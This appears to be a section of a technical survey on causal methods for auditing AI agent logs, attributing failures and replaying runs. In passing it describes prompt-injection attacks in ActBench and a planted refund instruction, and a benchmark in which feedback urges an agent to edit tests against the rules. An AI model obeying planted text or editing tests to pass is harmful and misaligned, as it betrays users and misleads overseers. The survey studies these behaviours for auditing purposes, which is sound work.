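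The default settings also leave out the model's inputs, which a causal analysis needs most. The conventions make input messages and system instructions optional, and Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that users must turn on the capture of prompts and outputs. A log with default settings therefore cannot support the earlier argument that a complete record of inputs rules out hidden common causes of a model's decisions. An auditor who expects to rely on that argument has to arrange full capture before any incident, within the limits of data protection law.

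### Lost records and records of failures only

An empty stretch of log can mean that nothing happened or that recording stopped. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) describes a system in which every service stays available and error rates stay low while one transfer silently drops events.

Even when records are lost at random, an indirect effect can look direct. Suppose half of all errors lead to one retry, a fifth of retries lead to a deletion, and retries and deletions have no other causes. Then 1,000 errors produce 500 retries and 100 deletions. If the log loses a random fifth of the retries, 600 errors have no retry on record, and 20 deletions follow them. Errors then seem to affect deletions directly, although every deletion came through a retry.

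If the log loses all records for long stretches, the outages act as a hidden common cause. Suppose errors and deletions are unrelated, deletions occur at 0.1 per hour, and outages cover a fifth of the time. The recorded deletion rate shortly after a recorded error is about 0.1 per hour, because the log was working then, but the recorded rate over the whole period is 0.08 per hour. Losses may also coincide with heavy load. The Collector's batch processor holds back new requests when the pipeline is full, and a program that cannot deliver its records may eventually discard them.

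If records are numbered consecutively, a gap in the numbers shows that an individual record was lost. To detect outages, the logging software can write a short record every minute, even when the agent does nothing. An auditor can then exclude the outages from the analysis, and the rate in the example returns to 0.1 both after an error and overall.

Some tools write a record only when they fail. Such a record also shows that the agent was active, and an auditor can mistake the effect of that activity for an effect of the failure. Suppose an agent is switched on for 1,000 hours but works for only 200 of them. It makes 20 deletions while working, and errors have no effect on how often it deletes. If 100 of the working hours fall within ten minutes after an error, they should contain about 10 deletions, or 0.1 per hour. The other 900 hours contain the remaining 10, or about 0.011 per hour. The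 ninefold difference comes entirely from the 800 idle hours. If the log also recorded successful commands, the auditor could compare working hours after an error with other working hours and would find about 0.1 deletions per hour in both.

Tools should log every attempt and its outcome. The OpenTelemetry conventions require an error type only for operations that ended in an error, so a record without one could mean either that the operation succeeded or that the software failed to capture the error. An explicit entry for success would distinguish the two cases.

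### Keeping only the failed runs

The records of AI coding agents are expensive to store, as CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) points out, so companies have a reason to discard many of them. At the start or end of a run, they can decide whether to keep its records. OpenTelemetry lists fields that should be available at the start for this purpose, such as the provider and the requested model. A decision based on these fields cannot depend on what happens later in the run. Deciding at the end lets a company keep the slow and failed runs, which are the most useful for finding bugs, but it can make unrelated events look related.

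Suppose an agent's login expires in 10% of runs and its disk fills up in 10%, independently. Either problem makes the run fail, and nothing else does. The company keeps only the logs of failed runs.

| Login expires | Disk fills up | All runs | Runs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 100 | 100 |
| yes | no | 900 | 900 |
| no | yes | 900 | 900 |
| no | no | 8,100 | 0 |

Among all runs, the disk fills up 10% of the time whether or not the login expires. Among the runs kept, it fills up in 10% of those with an expired login and in 100% of the others. An auditor might conclude that an expired login protects the disk. Failure is a collider here, and the company has in effect controlled for it by deleting the successful runs.

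The false effect can also be in the opposite direction. Suppose the agent usually copes with one problem but often fails when it has both. Runs fail 1% of the time with neither problem, 2% with one and 40% with both. The company then keeps 157 runs. The disk fills up in 40 of the 58 runs with an expired login (69%) and in 18 of the 99 without one (18%), so an expired login seems to cause a full disk.

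Keeping a random share of the successful runs solves the problem if the company logs each run's probability of being kept. In the first case, a 5% share would be about 405 runs. If the auditor counts each one 20 times, they again represent 8,100 runs, and the disk fills up in 10% of runs whether or not the login has expired.

### Audits that start from incidents

An auditor often selects runs in a similar way, by collecting those that went wrong. If 40 of 50 runs with a deletion contain a tool error, that is little evidence that tool errors cause deletions when 80% of runs without a deletion also contain one.

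Epidemiologists solve this with a case-control study, which compares the cases with a random sample of people who do not have the disease. Suppose the auditor randomly draws 50 runs without a deletion and finds an error in 20. The odds of an error are 40 to 10 in the runs with a deletion and 20 to 30 in the runs without one, so the odds ratio is 4/(2/3) = 6. Apart from chance, this ratio would be the same in the full log, even if the auditor sampled only one in 1,000 of the runs without a deletion. When deletions are rare, the odds ratio is also close to the risk of a deletion in runs with an error divided by the risk in runs without one. The auditor cannot tell from the sample alone how common deletions are.

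People tend to look harder for errors when they know a transcript comes from an incident. To give both groups equal scrutiny, whoever labels the errors should not know which runs ended in a deletion. The company should also save the logs of randomly chosen comparison runs as soon as it learns of an incident, before it routinely deletes them.

### Runs that stop early

A deletion may end a run, for example because the user notices it and intervenes. Suppose errors occur once an hour on average and are unrelated to deletions. Runs last an hour unless a deletion ends them, which happens 30 minutes in on average. Runs with a deletion will contain about 0.5 errors and the others 1, so errors will appear to prevent deletions. For a deletion in minute 20, the auditor should count errors only in the first 20 minutes of comparison runs that lasted at least that long.

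It is harder to correct for a monitor that stops runs before the harm occurs. Suppose that without a monitor, 20 of 100 runs with an error would lead to a deletion, compared with 10 of 100 runs without an error. A monitor that watches the agent only after errors stops 15 of the 20. The log then shows 5 deletions in the runs with an error and 10 in the runs without, although errors double the risk. The company should therefore log when and why each run stopped, and which action the agent had just requested. If the log shows that the agent requested a deletion in all 15 stopped runs, the auditor can count requested deletions instead of completed ones, which gives 20 and 10.

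## Finding the cause of a single incident from its transcript

Suppose an auditor has shown that tool errors raise the rate of deletions. A customer whose lock file disappeared after a tool error still wants to know whether that error caused the deletion. General rates alone cannot settle that, but they narrow the range of possible answers.

The excess rate gives a first estimate. In the first example, if errors explained the whole difference in rates, they would account for ten of the eleven deletions that followed them, or 91%. Splitting the same hours by workspace changes the estimate. In private workspaces the rates were 0.08 with errors and 0.0036 without, so errors account for about 96%. In shared workspaces they were 0.12 and 0.08, so errors account for 33%. An auditor who applied the overall 91% to a customer with a shared workspace would overstate the likelihood that the error caused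 the deletion almost threefold. Splitting the log further, by task or by the wording of the request, would change the estimate again, and a split fine enough to describe this one run leaves no other runs to compare it with.

The 33% is exact if errors never prevent deletions, but otherwise it is a lower limit. Shared workspaces had nine deletions in the 75 hours after an error, and at the lower rate they would have had six. Those six may have happened regardless, with errors causing the other three. But errors may instead have prevented six deletions, by making agents stop and ask, and caused all nine that occurred. The rates are the same in both cases, so the log is compatible with any probability from 33% to 100% that an error caused a given deletion.

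### Triggering probabilities

A Hawkes model gives a more specific answer because it takes into account when each earlier event happened. The share of credit that the fitting algorithm gives each source is also a probability. For a retry at time s and a deletion at time t, it is the retry's contribution divided by the total intensity:

$$p = \frac{\varphi_{DR}(t-s)}{\lambda_D(t)}$$

Suppose that when a deletion occurs, the base rate of deletions is 0.01 per hour and an earlier retry adds 0.04. (In the earlier influence-matrix example, a retry's contribution falls to 0.04 after about 34 minutes.) The model treats deletions as coming from separate random streams, one for the background and one for each earlier event, so the probability that a stream produced this deletion is its share of the total rate at that moment. Under the model, the retry triggered the deletion with probability 0.04/0.05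 = 80%, and the background produced it with probability 20%.

An auditor can also trace the cause of the retry. If the retry came two minutes after a tool error, the error contributed 2.46 of the 2.66 retries per hour expected at that moment, or 92%. The probability that the error triggered the retry and the retry triggered the deletion is then 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74%.

These probabilities are only as accurate as the fitted kernel. Few deletions happen half an hour after a retry, so the data barely determine the kernel's value there. If retries triggered as many deletions but with an average delay of five minutes instead of ten, the retry's contribution after 34 minutes would be 0.0027, and the probability would drop from 80% to 21%.

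A hidden common cause distorts attribution more. In the wake-up example, the fitted model had 0.3 deletions per error and a base rate of 0.12 deletions per hour, although errors had no effect. If those 0.3 deletions are spread evenly over the ten minutes after an error, each error adds 1.8 deletions per hour to the rate during that time. For a deletion in that window, the model would give a probability of 1.8/1.92, or 94%, that the error caused it, when the true probability is zero.

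### Influence between individual events

An ordinary Hawkes model gives every retry the same kernel. Wu, Idé and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Granger Causality from Instance-wise Self-attentive Hawkes Processes*, let the strength of influence differ for each pair of events. Their motive was partly medical, since a doctor wants to know which earlier event led to this patient's symptom. In simplified notation, the intensity is

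$$\lambda(t) = \mu(t) + \sum_{j:\,t_j < t} \alpha_j\,\phi_j(t-t_j)$$

where a neural network calculates the strength $\alpha_j$ and the rate of decay from the two events and their surroundings. The network uses attention, the mechanism by which language models weigh earlier words. Contributions still add up, so an auditor can divide one of them by the total as before. However, the network describes each event only by its type and the time since the previous event, so it cannot distinguish a retried delete command from a retried search unless the log gives them different types. The background term $\mu(t)$ also depends on the history here, which means that an earlier event can have an influence its own $\alpha_j$ does not show.

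*TRACE* (Math and Lienhart, 2026) builds a graph of individual events from a single sequence. Like seq2cause, it uses a model trained to predict the next event. It estimates how much knowing that one event occurred reduces uncertainty about a later one, given what came before, and links the two events if the reduction exceeds a threshold.

TRACE assumes that the log omits no common cause and that the trained model is close to the truth. The second assumption is strict, because under its formula the guarantee covers no link unless the divergence between the true and predicted probabilities is below about 0.0023 nats (a unit of information). The method may well work outside its guarantee. The estimate also averages over histories that the trained model simulates, so it describes what usually happens at such a point in a sequence. This is still a general claim, though a much more detailed one.

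### Who&When and the decisive step

Both methods ignore the text of a run, but most research on failed agents has a language model read the transcript and name the step at fault, a task called failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later studies use. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Of these, 126 are runs of at most ten steps by automatically assembled teams, and 58 are longer runs, of up to 130 steps, by a hand-built team called Magentic-One. The tasks are mostly questions that require searching the web or working with files.

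The goal is to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run after someone replaces agent i's mistaken action at step t with a correct one. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z\big(\tau^{(i,t)}\big) = 0$$

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

This is a counterfactual definition, like asking whether the agent would have deleted the lock file if the first command had succeeded. But it is ambiguous about the steps after t, which Zhang and colleagues adjust "to ensure correctness" while leaving the earlier steps unchanged. If that includes repairing later mistakes, a harmless slip in step 2 counts as decisive even when an unrelated mistake in step 8 ruined the run. An intervention on step 2 alone would let the agents continue as they normally do, so they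 could still make the mistake in step 8.

With GPT-4o as the reader, the best prompt for naming the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best prompt for naming the step was right in 14.2%. Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a best agent-level accuracy of 82.1%, by Claude Opus 5 on the long runs. The best step-level accuracy was 52.4% on short runs (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 39.3% on long runs (Claude Opus 4.8). These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long runs. If those are the sizes, 39.3% is 11 of 28 runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 58%.

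The mistaken step is hard to find partly because the consequences of a mistake often look worse than the mistake. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, describe a run in which a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agent spent later steps on conspicuous attempts to recover. Their method, SOAP, scores how unusual each step looks in a language model's internal activations, then passes part of each score back to the earlier steps that the model attended to most. On short runs, passing the scores back raised step accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%.

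Zheng and colleagues also found that a model's activations can help locate the mistake. On short runs, the small model Qwen 7B identified the right step at most 14.3% of the time when prompted, while a simple classifier trained on its activations did so 47.6% of the time. The classifier learned from human labels, so it may partly have learned where annotators tend to place the mistake.

### Graphs drawn from one transcript

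Several methods first draw a graph of the run to trace a visible symptom to an earlier source. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents one called CHIEF. A language model splits the transcript into subtasks, summarizes what each agent observed, thought, did and got back, and links steps where the output of one became the input of another. It also states what each subtask should have achieved. CHIEF then works backward from the end and collects the steps that fell short, dropping those that went wrong only because their input was wrong and those whose error a later step repaired.

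When CHIEF was given the correct answer to the task, it identified the right agent in 76.8% of short runs and 77.6% of long ones, and the right step in 52.0% of short runs and 29.3% of long ones. These results depend heavily on the model that reads the transcript. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues reran CHIEF without the correct answers on a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, and it identified the right step in 28.6% of short runs and 3.5% of long ones.

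*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether an earlier step was necessary for a later one, meaning that the later step would not have occurred without it, and whether it was sufficient to bring the later step about. The graph gets an arrow only if both are true. To judge a candidate step, DCFA writes corrected versions of every step up to that point, leaves the later steps as they were, and has a language model estimate the outcome. DCFA does not rerun the agents, so the later steps still respond to mistakes that the edited transcript no longer contains.

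DCFA also widens the definition of a decisive error. If no single correction would make the run succeed, the decisive error is the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. The Who&When labels follow the original definition, so DCFA's accuracy on them does not test the wider one.

The arrows in CHIEF and DCFA come from a language model's judgment of one run, whereas a dependence graph summarizes a comparison across many moments or runs. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, come closer to a dependence graph by running causal discovery on agent traces. They describe each step by features such as its difficulty, its timing and the consistency of its text. A neural network condenses the task and the configuration into a context vector meant to stand in for common causes. The algorithm tests which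 dependences remain given that vector, assigns them directions, and ranks steps by their estimated effect on the failure.

Ma and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers the true graph, but only with unlimited data, under faithfulness, and if the context vector captures every common cause. A run of ten steps provides far too little data to meet the first condition. The method also seems to get the direction of causation wrong. When agent A passes bad data to agent B, both the data and the damage travel from A to B, but the method reverses every data link and treats the result as pointing from cause to effect. Although the reversed links are not causal, they are a sensible way to trace a symptom to its source, and without them step accuracy on short runs fell from 36.2% to 28.1%.

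Their method identified the right agent in 48.5% of short runs and 56.8% of long ones. GPT-4o with a plain prompt did better on the short runs, at 54.3%. The table compares step-level accuracy across methods.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, reading step by step | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | 36.2% | 18.2% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |
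| CHIEF | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| Best prompted model in Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% | 39.3% |
| DCFA | 53.2% | 24.1% |

The studies used different subsets of the runs, and only some gave the method the correct answer, so small differences between their results mean little. Graphs appear to help a given model. With DeepSeek-R1 on short runs, DCFA reached 53.2% and the best competing method 40.5%. But newer models given plain prompts do about as well as older models that draw graphs.

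### Labels assigned by reading

All these percentages measure agreement with people who read the transcripts. Three experts chose the decisive steps in Who&When, spending 84 hours in total. Each was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Although the definition of a decisive step is counterfactual, nobody replaced the chosen step and ran the agents again to see whether they would succeed. The labels are therefore expert opinions about what would have happened, and a method may be right about the cause even when it disagrees with them, or wrong when it agrees.

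Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label assigned by reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that accompanies it. They point to MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure drawn from 150 transcripts. Its developers reported that verification failures were also frequent in successful runs, so a reader who finds one in a failed run may wrongly blame it. A successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem by inserting known errors into replayed runs. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs still have more than one acceptable answer.

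Naming one step as the cause can also misdescribe what happened. Suppose a supervising agent tells both a script and another agent to delete the same lock file, and either command would have been enough. Correcting only one command would still leave the file deleted, so neither is decisive on its own. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, discuss such cases. They also discuss commands that would have caused the harm if something else had not caused it first, and omissions, such as a supervisor that never ordered a halt.

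They replace the single culprit with a degree of responsibility from the theory of actual causation. Let X be a smallest set of events whose change would have averted the harm, while a set W of other events stays as it was. Each event in X then gets the degree

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

Preventing the deletion requires changing both commands, so X has two members, W is empty, and each command gets a degree of ½. If the other agent had deleted the file before the script ran, the script's command would get 0. These degrees are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1. They also depend on a correct causal model of the incident, so Du and Chen rerun the system without a suspected cause before reporting it.

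### The route of attacks in ActBench

Accurate labels can still mislead when someone counts them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp demonstrate this with ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs on 300 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is harmless, and the other contains planted text meant to make the agent do something unsafe. They asked which route carried the planted text in the attacks that worked. For 266 pairs, fixed rules could classify the route as either a response from an online service or something local, such as a file, the agent's memory or a tool description.

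Of the 9,199 successful attacks, 84.9% came through service responses. This share mainly reflects how the benchmark's developers built it, since 84.6% of the labeled tasks used that route. The share alone is therefore not a strong reason to guard service responses first. The published counts imply nearly equal success rates, 57.9% for attacks through services and 56.5% for local ones. After adjustment for the type of attack and the type of unsafe behavior, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02.

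The data do not show that the two routes are equally dangerous either. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp counted only runs where they could find the agent's first contact with the planted text, local attacks succeeded more often than service attacks (65.8% compared with 58.5%). But they could find that contact in 97% of the service runs and only 69% of the local ones, so the two groups are not comparable.

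A company that counts routes in its own incidents needs a sample of harmless runs for the same reason.

### The case for reading transcripts

Having a model read a transcript takes little enough compute to do for every run. According to Wang and colleagues' figures for CHIEF, reading a long Who&When transcript once takes about 21,600 tokens, while a method that relies on repeated replays takes 20 times as many. Reading also works when nobody can repeat the run because the provider has withdrawn the model or the files have changed.

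Errors about single runs matter less when the aim is to decide where to look. On the Magentic-One runs, the agent that human experts blamed most often was also the one that all three of the original GPT-4o prompting methods blamed most often, although the methods rarely found the exact step. Agents that act more often tend to be blamed more, as in ActBench, so an auditor should divide each agent's blame count by the number of steps it took. Finding the approximate step is also useful. In one of *DeFA*'s tests on Who&When, step-by-step reading found the exact step in 27.2% of runs and came within three steps of it in 60.9%, which narrows the search considerably in a run of 100 steps but not in a run of ten.

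A reader can also rule out some explanations, such as a reaction to an error message that never entered the model's input. If the deletion command contains a file path that appears in only one earlier tool result, the agent very probably got the path from there. The model's written reasoning may name the lock file as the obstacle. This makes the explanation more specific, but the agent might still have deleted the file if the earlier command had succeeded, and written down a different reason.

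Some evidence suggests that explanations found by reading are worth testing. Ma and colleagues took 50 failed runs, had GPT-4o rewrite the step that their method identified as the cause of the failure, and restarted the agents from there. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% after a random change. Because the random changes were not informed repairs, the comparison does not separate the effect of finding the right step from the effect of rewriting a step sensibly. An equally sensible rewrite of a different step would have been a better control.

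## Replay and randomized interventions

A transcript contains only one continuation from each point in a run. A replay restarts the agent from a recorded point, with or without a change. If an auditor can replay the agent many times from the same point, those replays provide the comparison runs that a single incident lacks.

Take the customer whose lock file disappeared after a "permission denied" error. A replay experiment to test whether the error made the difference has four steps:

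1. Restore the files, their permissions and everything the agent had read to the moment before the first delete command ran.
2. Correct the folder's permissions, so that the command will succeed, and change nothing else.
3. Let the same agent continue on its own until it stops, and note whether it deletes the lock file. Repeat this from the restored state, say 20 times, because the model's output is partly random.
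4. Restore the original state another 20 times, leave the permissions wrong, and let the agent continue.

Suppose the agent deletes the lock file in 12 of the 20 unchanged continuations and in 2 of the 20 with corrected permissions. At that point in that run, the error raised the chance of a deletion from about 10% to about 60%. With so few continuations, the 95% interval for this difference runs from roughly 25 to 75 percentage points. If we treat the two rates as exact, the probability that the error caused the customer's loss is at least (0.6 − 0.1)/0.6, or 83%. This is the excess-rate calculation from the previous section, but it no longer relies on other workspaces and tasks.

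The auditor needs the unchanged continuations as a baseline. If the agent had deleted the file in only 1 of the 20 unchanged continuations, the recorded deletion would have been unlikely even with the error, and seeing no deletions after the correction would provide almost no evidence about the error's effect. An auditor who ran only the corrected version would see 20 runs without a deletion and might well conclude that the error caused it. Rare outcomes also require many more continuations. An auditor needs about 280 in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% rate from a 1% rate.

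### The placebo arm in ReplayRCA

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds a benchmark around this comparison. It tests whether a language model can repair another agent's failed run by changing one action. The runs take place in a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents compensate customers for late deliveries, apply product recalls and book damaged stock. A program compares the final refunds, orders, stock and emails with the correct ones, so the score does not depend on a model's judgment.

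Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat, which left 62 runs with an average of 66 steps. They gave a diagnosing model the whole transcript of each run and told it that the run had failed, but not why. The model then selected a step and a replacement action. The software rebuilt the state before that step by repeating every recorded action and checking that each result matched the original byte for byte. It then executed the replacement, and the original agent continued on its own five times. The diagnosing model could not pass instructions to the agent, because the software discarded or shortened any free text in the replacement.

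The placebo arm goes through the same restoration but executes the agent's original action, followed by five new continuations. With $a_t$ for the original action at step t, a′ for the replacement and Y for success (1) or failure (0), the score is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') \;-\; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

The subtraction removes successes that the agent would have had anyway on a second try, which can be common. When Canale and Soulis restarted the runs at random steps with the original action, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. Restarts from the first irreversible action, such as a refund, had succeeded only 3.5% of the time. Selection explains some of the gap, because they had chosen the runs for their low success at that action. But the gap also suggests that an agent's chance of recovering depends on where it restarts, so the placebo should use the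 same step as the repair.

The best of 13 diagnosing models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest scored 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. Subtracting the placebo did change it, though, moving DeepSeek V4 Pro from fourth by raw success rate (53.2%) to ninth.

In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five in the placebo arm. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 instead made the agent look up an order nine steps earlier, which raised its successes from none to three. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund just before the email. None of those continuations succeeded, but three of the five placebo continuations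 did, so Gemini's score was −60, whereas without the placebo arm the change would have seemed ineffective rather than harmful.

A successful repair therefore does not show that a run went wrong at only one place. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the amount could repair the run. Knowing which repairs work helps an auditor choose a corrective action, but it doesn't settle which mistake is to blame.

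Replay also makes it less effective to always name the last step, a shortcut that works on some benchmarks scored by labels. According to a study that Canale and Soulis cite, this answer is correct in 67–96% of cases on existing benchmarks. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to act at the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1.

Another experiment tested whether models that explain failures well can also prevent them. A supervising model saw each irreversible action before the agent took it and could replace one action per run, without knowing how the run would end. In this role, GPT-6.1 Sol's effect on the 62 failing runs was 30.6 points, 14.5 points lower than when it diagnosed the same runs afterwards. The other three models tested in both roles showed no significant difference between the two.

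The benchmark covers one simulated environment, and 41 of the 62 failures came from a single agent. An attempt to add failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, produced only three repeated failures in 210 first attempts. All three were discarded as unstable because the agent succeeded in 60% to 80% of replays. A one-off incident involving a capable agent will probably resemble these three failures more than the 62 in the benchmark.

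### Different changes, different estimates

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) supports five changes to a step: redrawing the agent's decision from the same input, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history, and switching to another model.

Suppose a customer's message contains planted text telling an AI support agent to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. It decides on the refund in 60% of draws and always carries out its decision. Redrawing the decision therefore lowers the chance of a wrongful refund from the recorded 100% to 60%. Redrawing the harmless lookup has the same effect, because the agent then makes the later decision afresh too. Redrawing the steps after the decision changes nothing. Shah picks the latest step at which redrawing has an effect clearly different from zero,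 which here is the decision. If the agent occasionally failed to issue a refund it had decided on, Shah's method would pick the issuing step instead, given enough continuations to distinguish that step's small effect from zero.

When two steps cause a failure only together, Shah divides the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory. In his synthetic test, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing both gives a bad outcome 9% of the time, keeping one as recorded gives 30%, and keeping both gives 100%. Keeping a step as recorded adds 0.21 to the chance of failure if the other step is redrawn and 0.70 if the other is also kept. Each step's Shapley value is the average of these two numbers, 0.455. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third. He checked the method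 only on synthetic models with known answers, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

An auditor may instead want to test an explanation written in words. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to guess why a team of agents failed and to edit the plan or an instruction accordingly. The agents then continue three times from a saved checkpoint. In one case, the model guessed that an agent had failed to find a data file, although the agent had already opened it. Telling the agent to open the file did not help, which counted against the explanation. On three sets of web and research tasks, DoVer refuted 14–24% of explanations in this way. The tests were inconclusive for another 29–67%, often because the agents did not or could not follow the edited instruction. For example, one agent was told to jump to the bottom of a page but had no tool for doing so.

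DoVer compares the edited runs with the original failure, not with unedited continuations. Some of the edited runs would presumably have succeeded without the edit, but the experiment cannot show how many.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tries three model-written corrections for one step at a time and holds the step responsible if any of them turns failure into success. The paper reports repairing 555 of 1,299 failures. The 201 repairs on programming tasks were tested by running the code again, but a model predicted the outcomes of the other 354, so those results are closer to judgments from a transcript than to replay.

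Replay can also show how an agent uses its memory of past work. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a memory that lists earlier actions and the score each one received. The researchers either swapped the scores between actions or moved each action and its score together to a new position in the list. To allow for randomness in the model, they made two calls in each condition and subtracted the disagreement between identical calls. GPT-6 Astra's choices followed the scores, regardless of position. In a longer task, the agent ran three new experiments before submitting a result, but swapping the old scores still lowered its average final score from 0.618 to 0.359.

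*Who&When Pro* uses replay to add a cause instead of removing one. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts an error, and keeps the resulting failed run. The main uncertainty is whether the inserted errors resemble those that agents make on their own.

| Method | What changes | What it estimates | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReplayRCA | One action | Gain in success over a placebo | 51.3 points for the best model |
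| Causal Agent Replay | One or more decisions, drawn again | Each step's contribution to a bad outcome | 0.44 and 0.45 for two joint causes (exact value 0.455) |
| DoVer | A plan or instruction | Success after the edit | 18–28% of attempts at web and research tasks, 49% at math problems |
| CausalFlow | One step | Whether any of three corrections leads to success | 42.7% of failures, mostly by prediction |
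| ReplayLens | Scores or positions in a memory | Share of later choices that change | 0.81 after swapping scores, 0.00 after moving pairs |
| Who&When Pro | An error added to a successful run | Whether models can find a known cause | 12,326 labeled failures |

### Editing only the history

All these methods must restore the agent's situation accurately, and some change the agent's surroundings along with what it reads. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a stricter standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused its behavior. Their standard requires the researcher to restore a state, measure how accurately it was restored, edit only the history that the agent reads, and let the same agent continue. The state includes the files and databases around the agent as well as its running processes, with their open files and random number generators.

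They distinguish four kinds of edit:

- correcting errors in the history,
- attributing the same text to a different source,
- substituting neutral text of the same length, and
- inserting an error, an outdated value or a summary.

Replacing an error with neutral text separates the effect of the error from the effect of a long history, which might make an agent less reliable whatever it contains. The source of an error can also affect whether a model corrects it. In one cited experiment, researchers moved a wrong claim, word for word, from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory. This raised the rate at which the models explicitly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points.

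Because the surroundings stay fixed, such an edit estimates a controlled direct effect of what the agent reads. It can also create a situation that would never arise in practice. Suppose the auditor leaves the lock-file customer's folder blocked but changes the error message to report success. If the agent then lists the folder, it finds the files that were reported as deleted. Its reaction to this contradiction is weak evidence of what it would have done after a real success. The edited history is realistic when the mismatch does occur in practice, as with the late timeouts mentioned earlier. Correcting the permissions, as in the first experiment, changes both the message and the folder, so it gives the total effect of the error.

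Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet run an experiment that meets their own standard. Earlier work has made each kind of edit, but none of the replay papers they reviewed reported how closely restored runs matched the originals. ReplayRCA, which they do not discuss, comes fairly close by checking every result up to the restart.

### Restored copies that matched only each other

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested whether identical snapshots are enough for an accurate replay. In their test environment, tool calls fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed program so that any difference had to come from the restoration. They saved the state at 24 points and restored each snapshot five times.

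At all 24 points, the five copies continued identically. But they differed from the original run's continuation at 9 of the points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The environment used a seeded stream of random numbers to decide when tools failed. By the time of the snapshot, the original run had used part of the stream, but the snapshot did not record how much, so each copy restarted the stream from the seed. As a result, the copies all had the same tool failures, which differed from those in the original run.

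When the researchers saved and restored the position in the stream, the copies matched the original at all 24 points. Rebuilding the state by repeating the recorded actions also worked. Checking only the final results would have missed the problem, because the program retried failed calls and always got the same final grade.

To test restoration, the auditor therefore has to compare at least one unchanged copy with the original run or a separate reconstruction of it. Comparing the copies with one another is not enough. Repetition is also less useful when continuations share random numbers. Five continuations with the same tool failures provide little more information about the effect of those failures than one would. To estimate a rate, the auditor should give each continuation in a group a different seed and, where possible, use the same set of seeds in both groups.

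Restoration can also fail without an error message. In a second environment, copying the saved database files back had no effect at first because the software kept using a version in memory.

### Randomizing interventions during a run

An auditor who cannot restore a past state can still experiment on running agents by choosing at random when to intervene. Suppose a company makes the delete tool fail at random in a test environment. Hidden common causes cannot explain any extra deletions after these failures, because neither a badly set-up workspace nor an unlogged wake-up affects the random draw. The design also ensures overlap, since the draw can make any call to the tool fail or leave it alone.

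If errors caused the whole difference between 0.11 and 0.01 deletions per hour in the first example, the chance of a deletion within ten minutes would be about 1.8% after an error and 0.17% otherwise. The company would need to make roughly 550 randomly chosen commands fail, and leave as many alone, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomized interventions at many points within each run. They used three benchmarks and intervened at every eligible point with probability one half.

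| Benchmark | Task | Random intervention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Retail | Customer support | Another model reviews a tool call before it runs | Task success |
| ToolSandbox | Tasks on a simulated phone | The same kind of review | Score for similarity to a correct run |
| ImpossibleBench | Programming, sometimes with contradictory tests | Feedback urges the agent to edit the tests, against the rules | Rule violation |

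Write h for the history before a decision. The effect of intervening there is

$$b(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid H = h\big]$$

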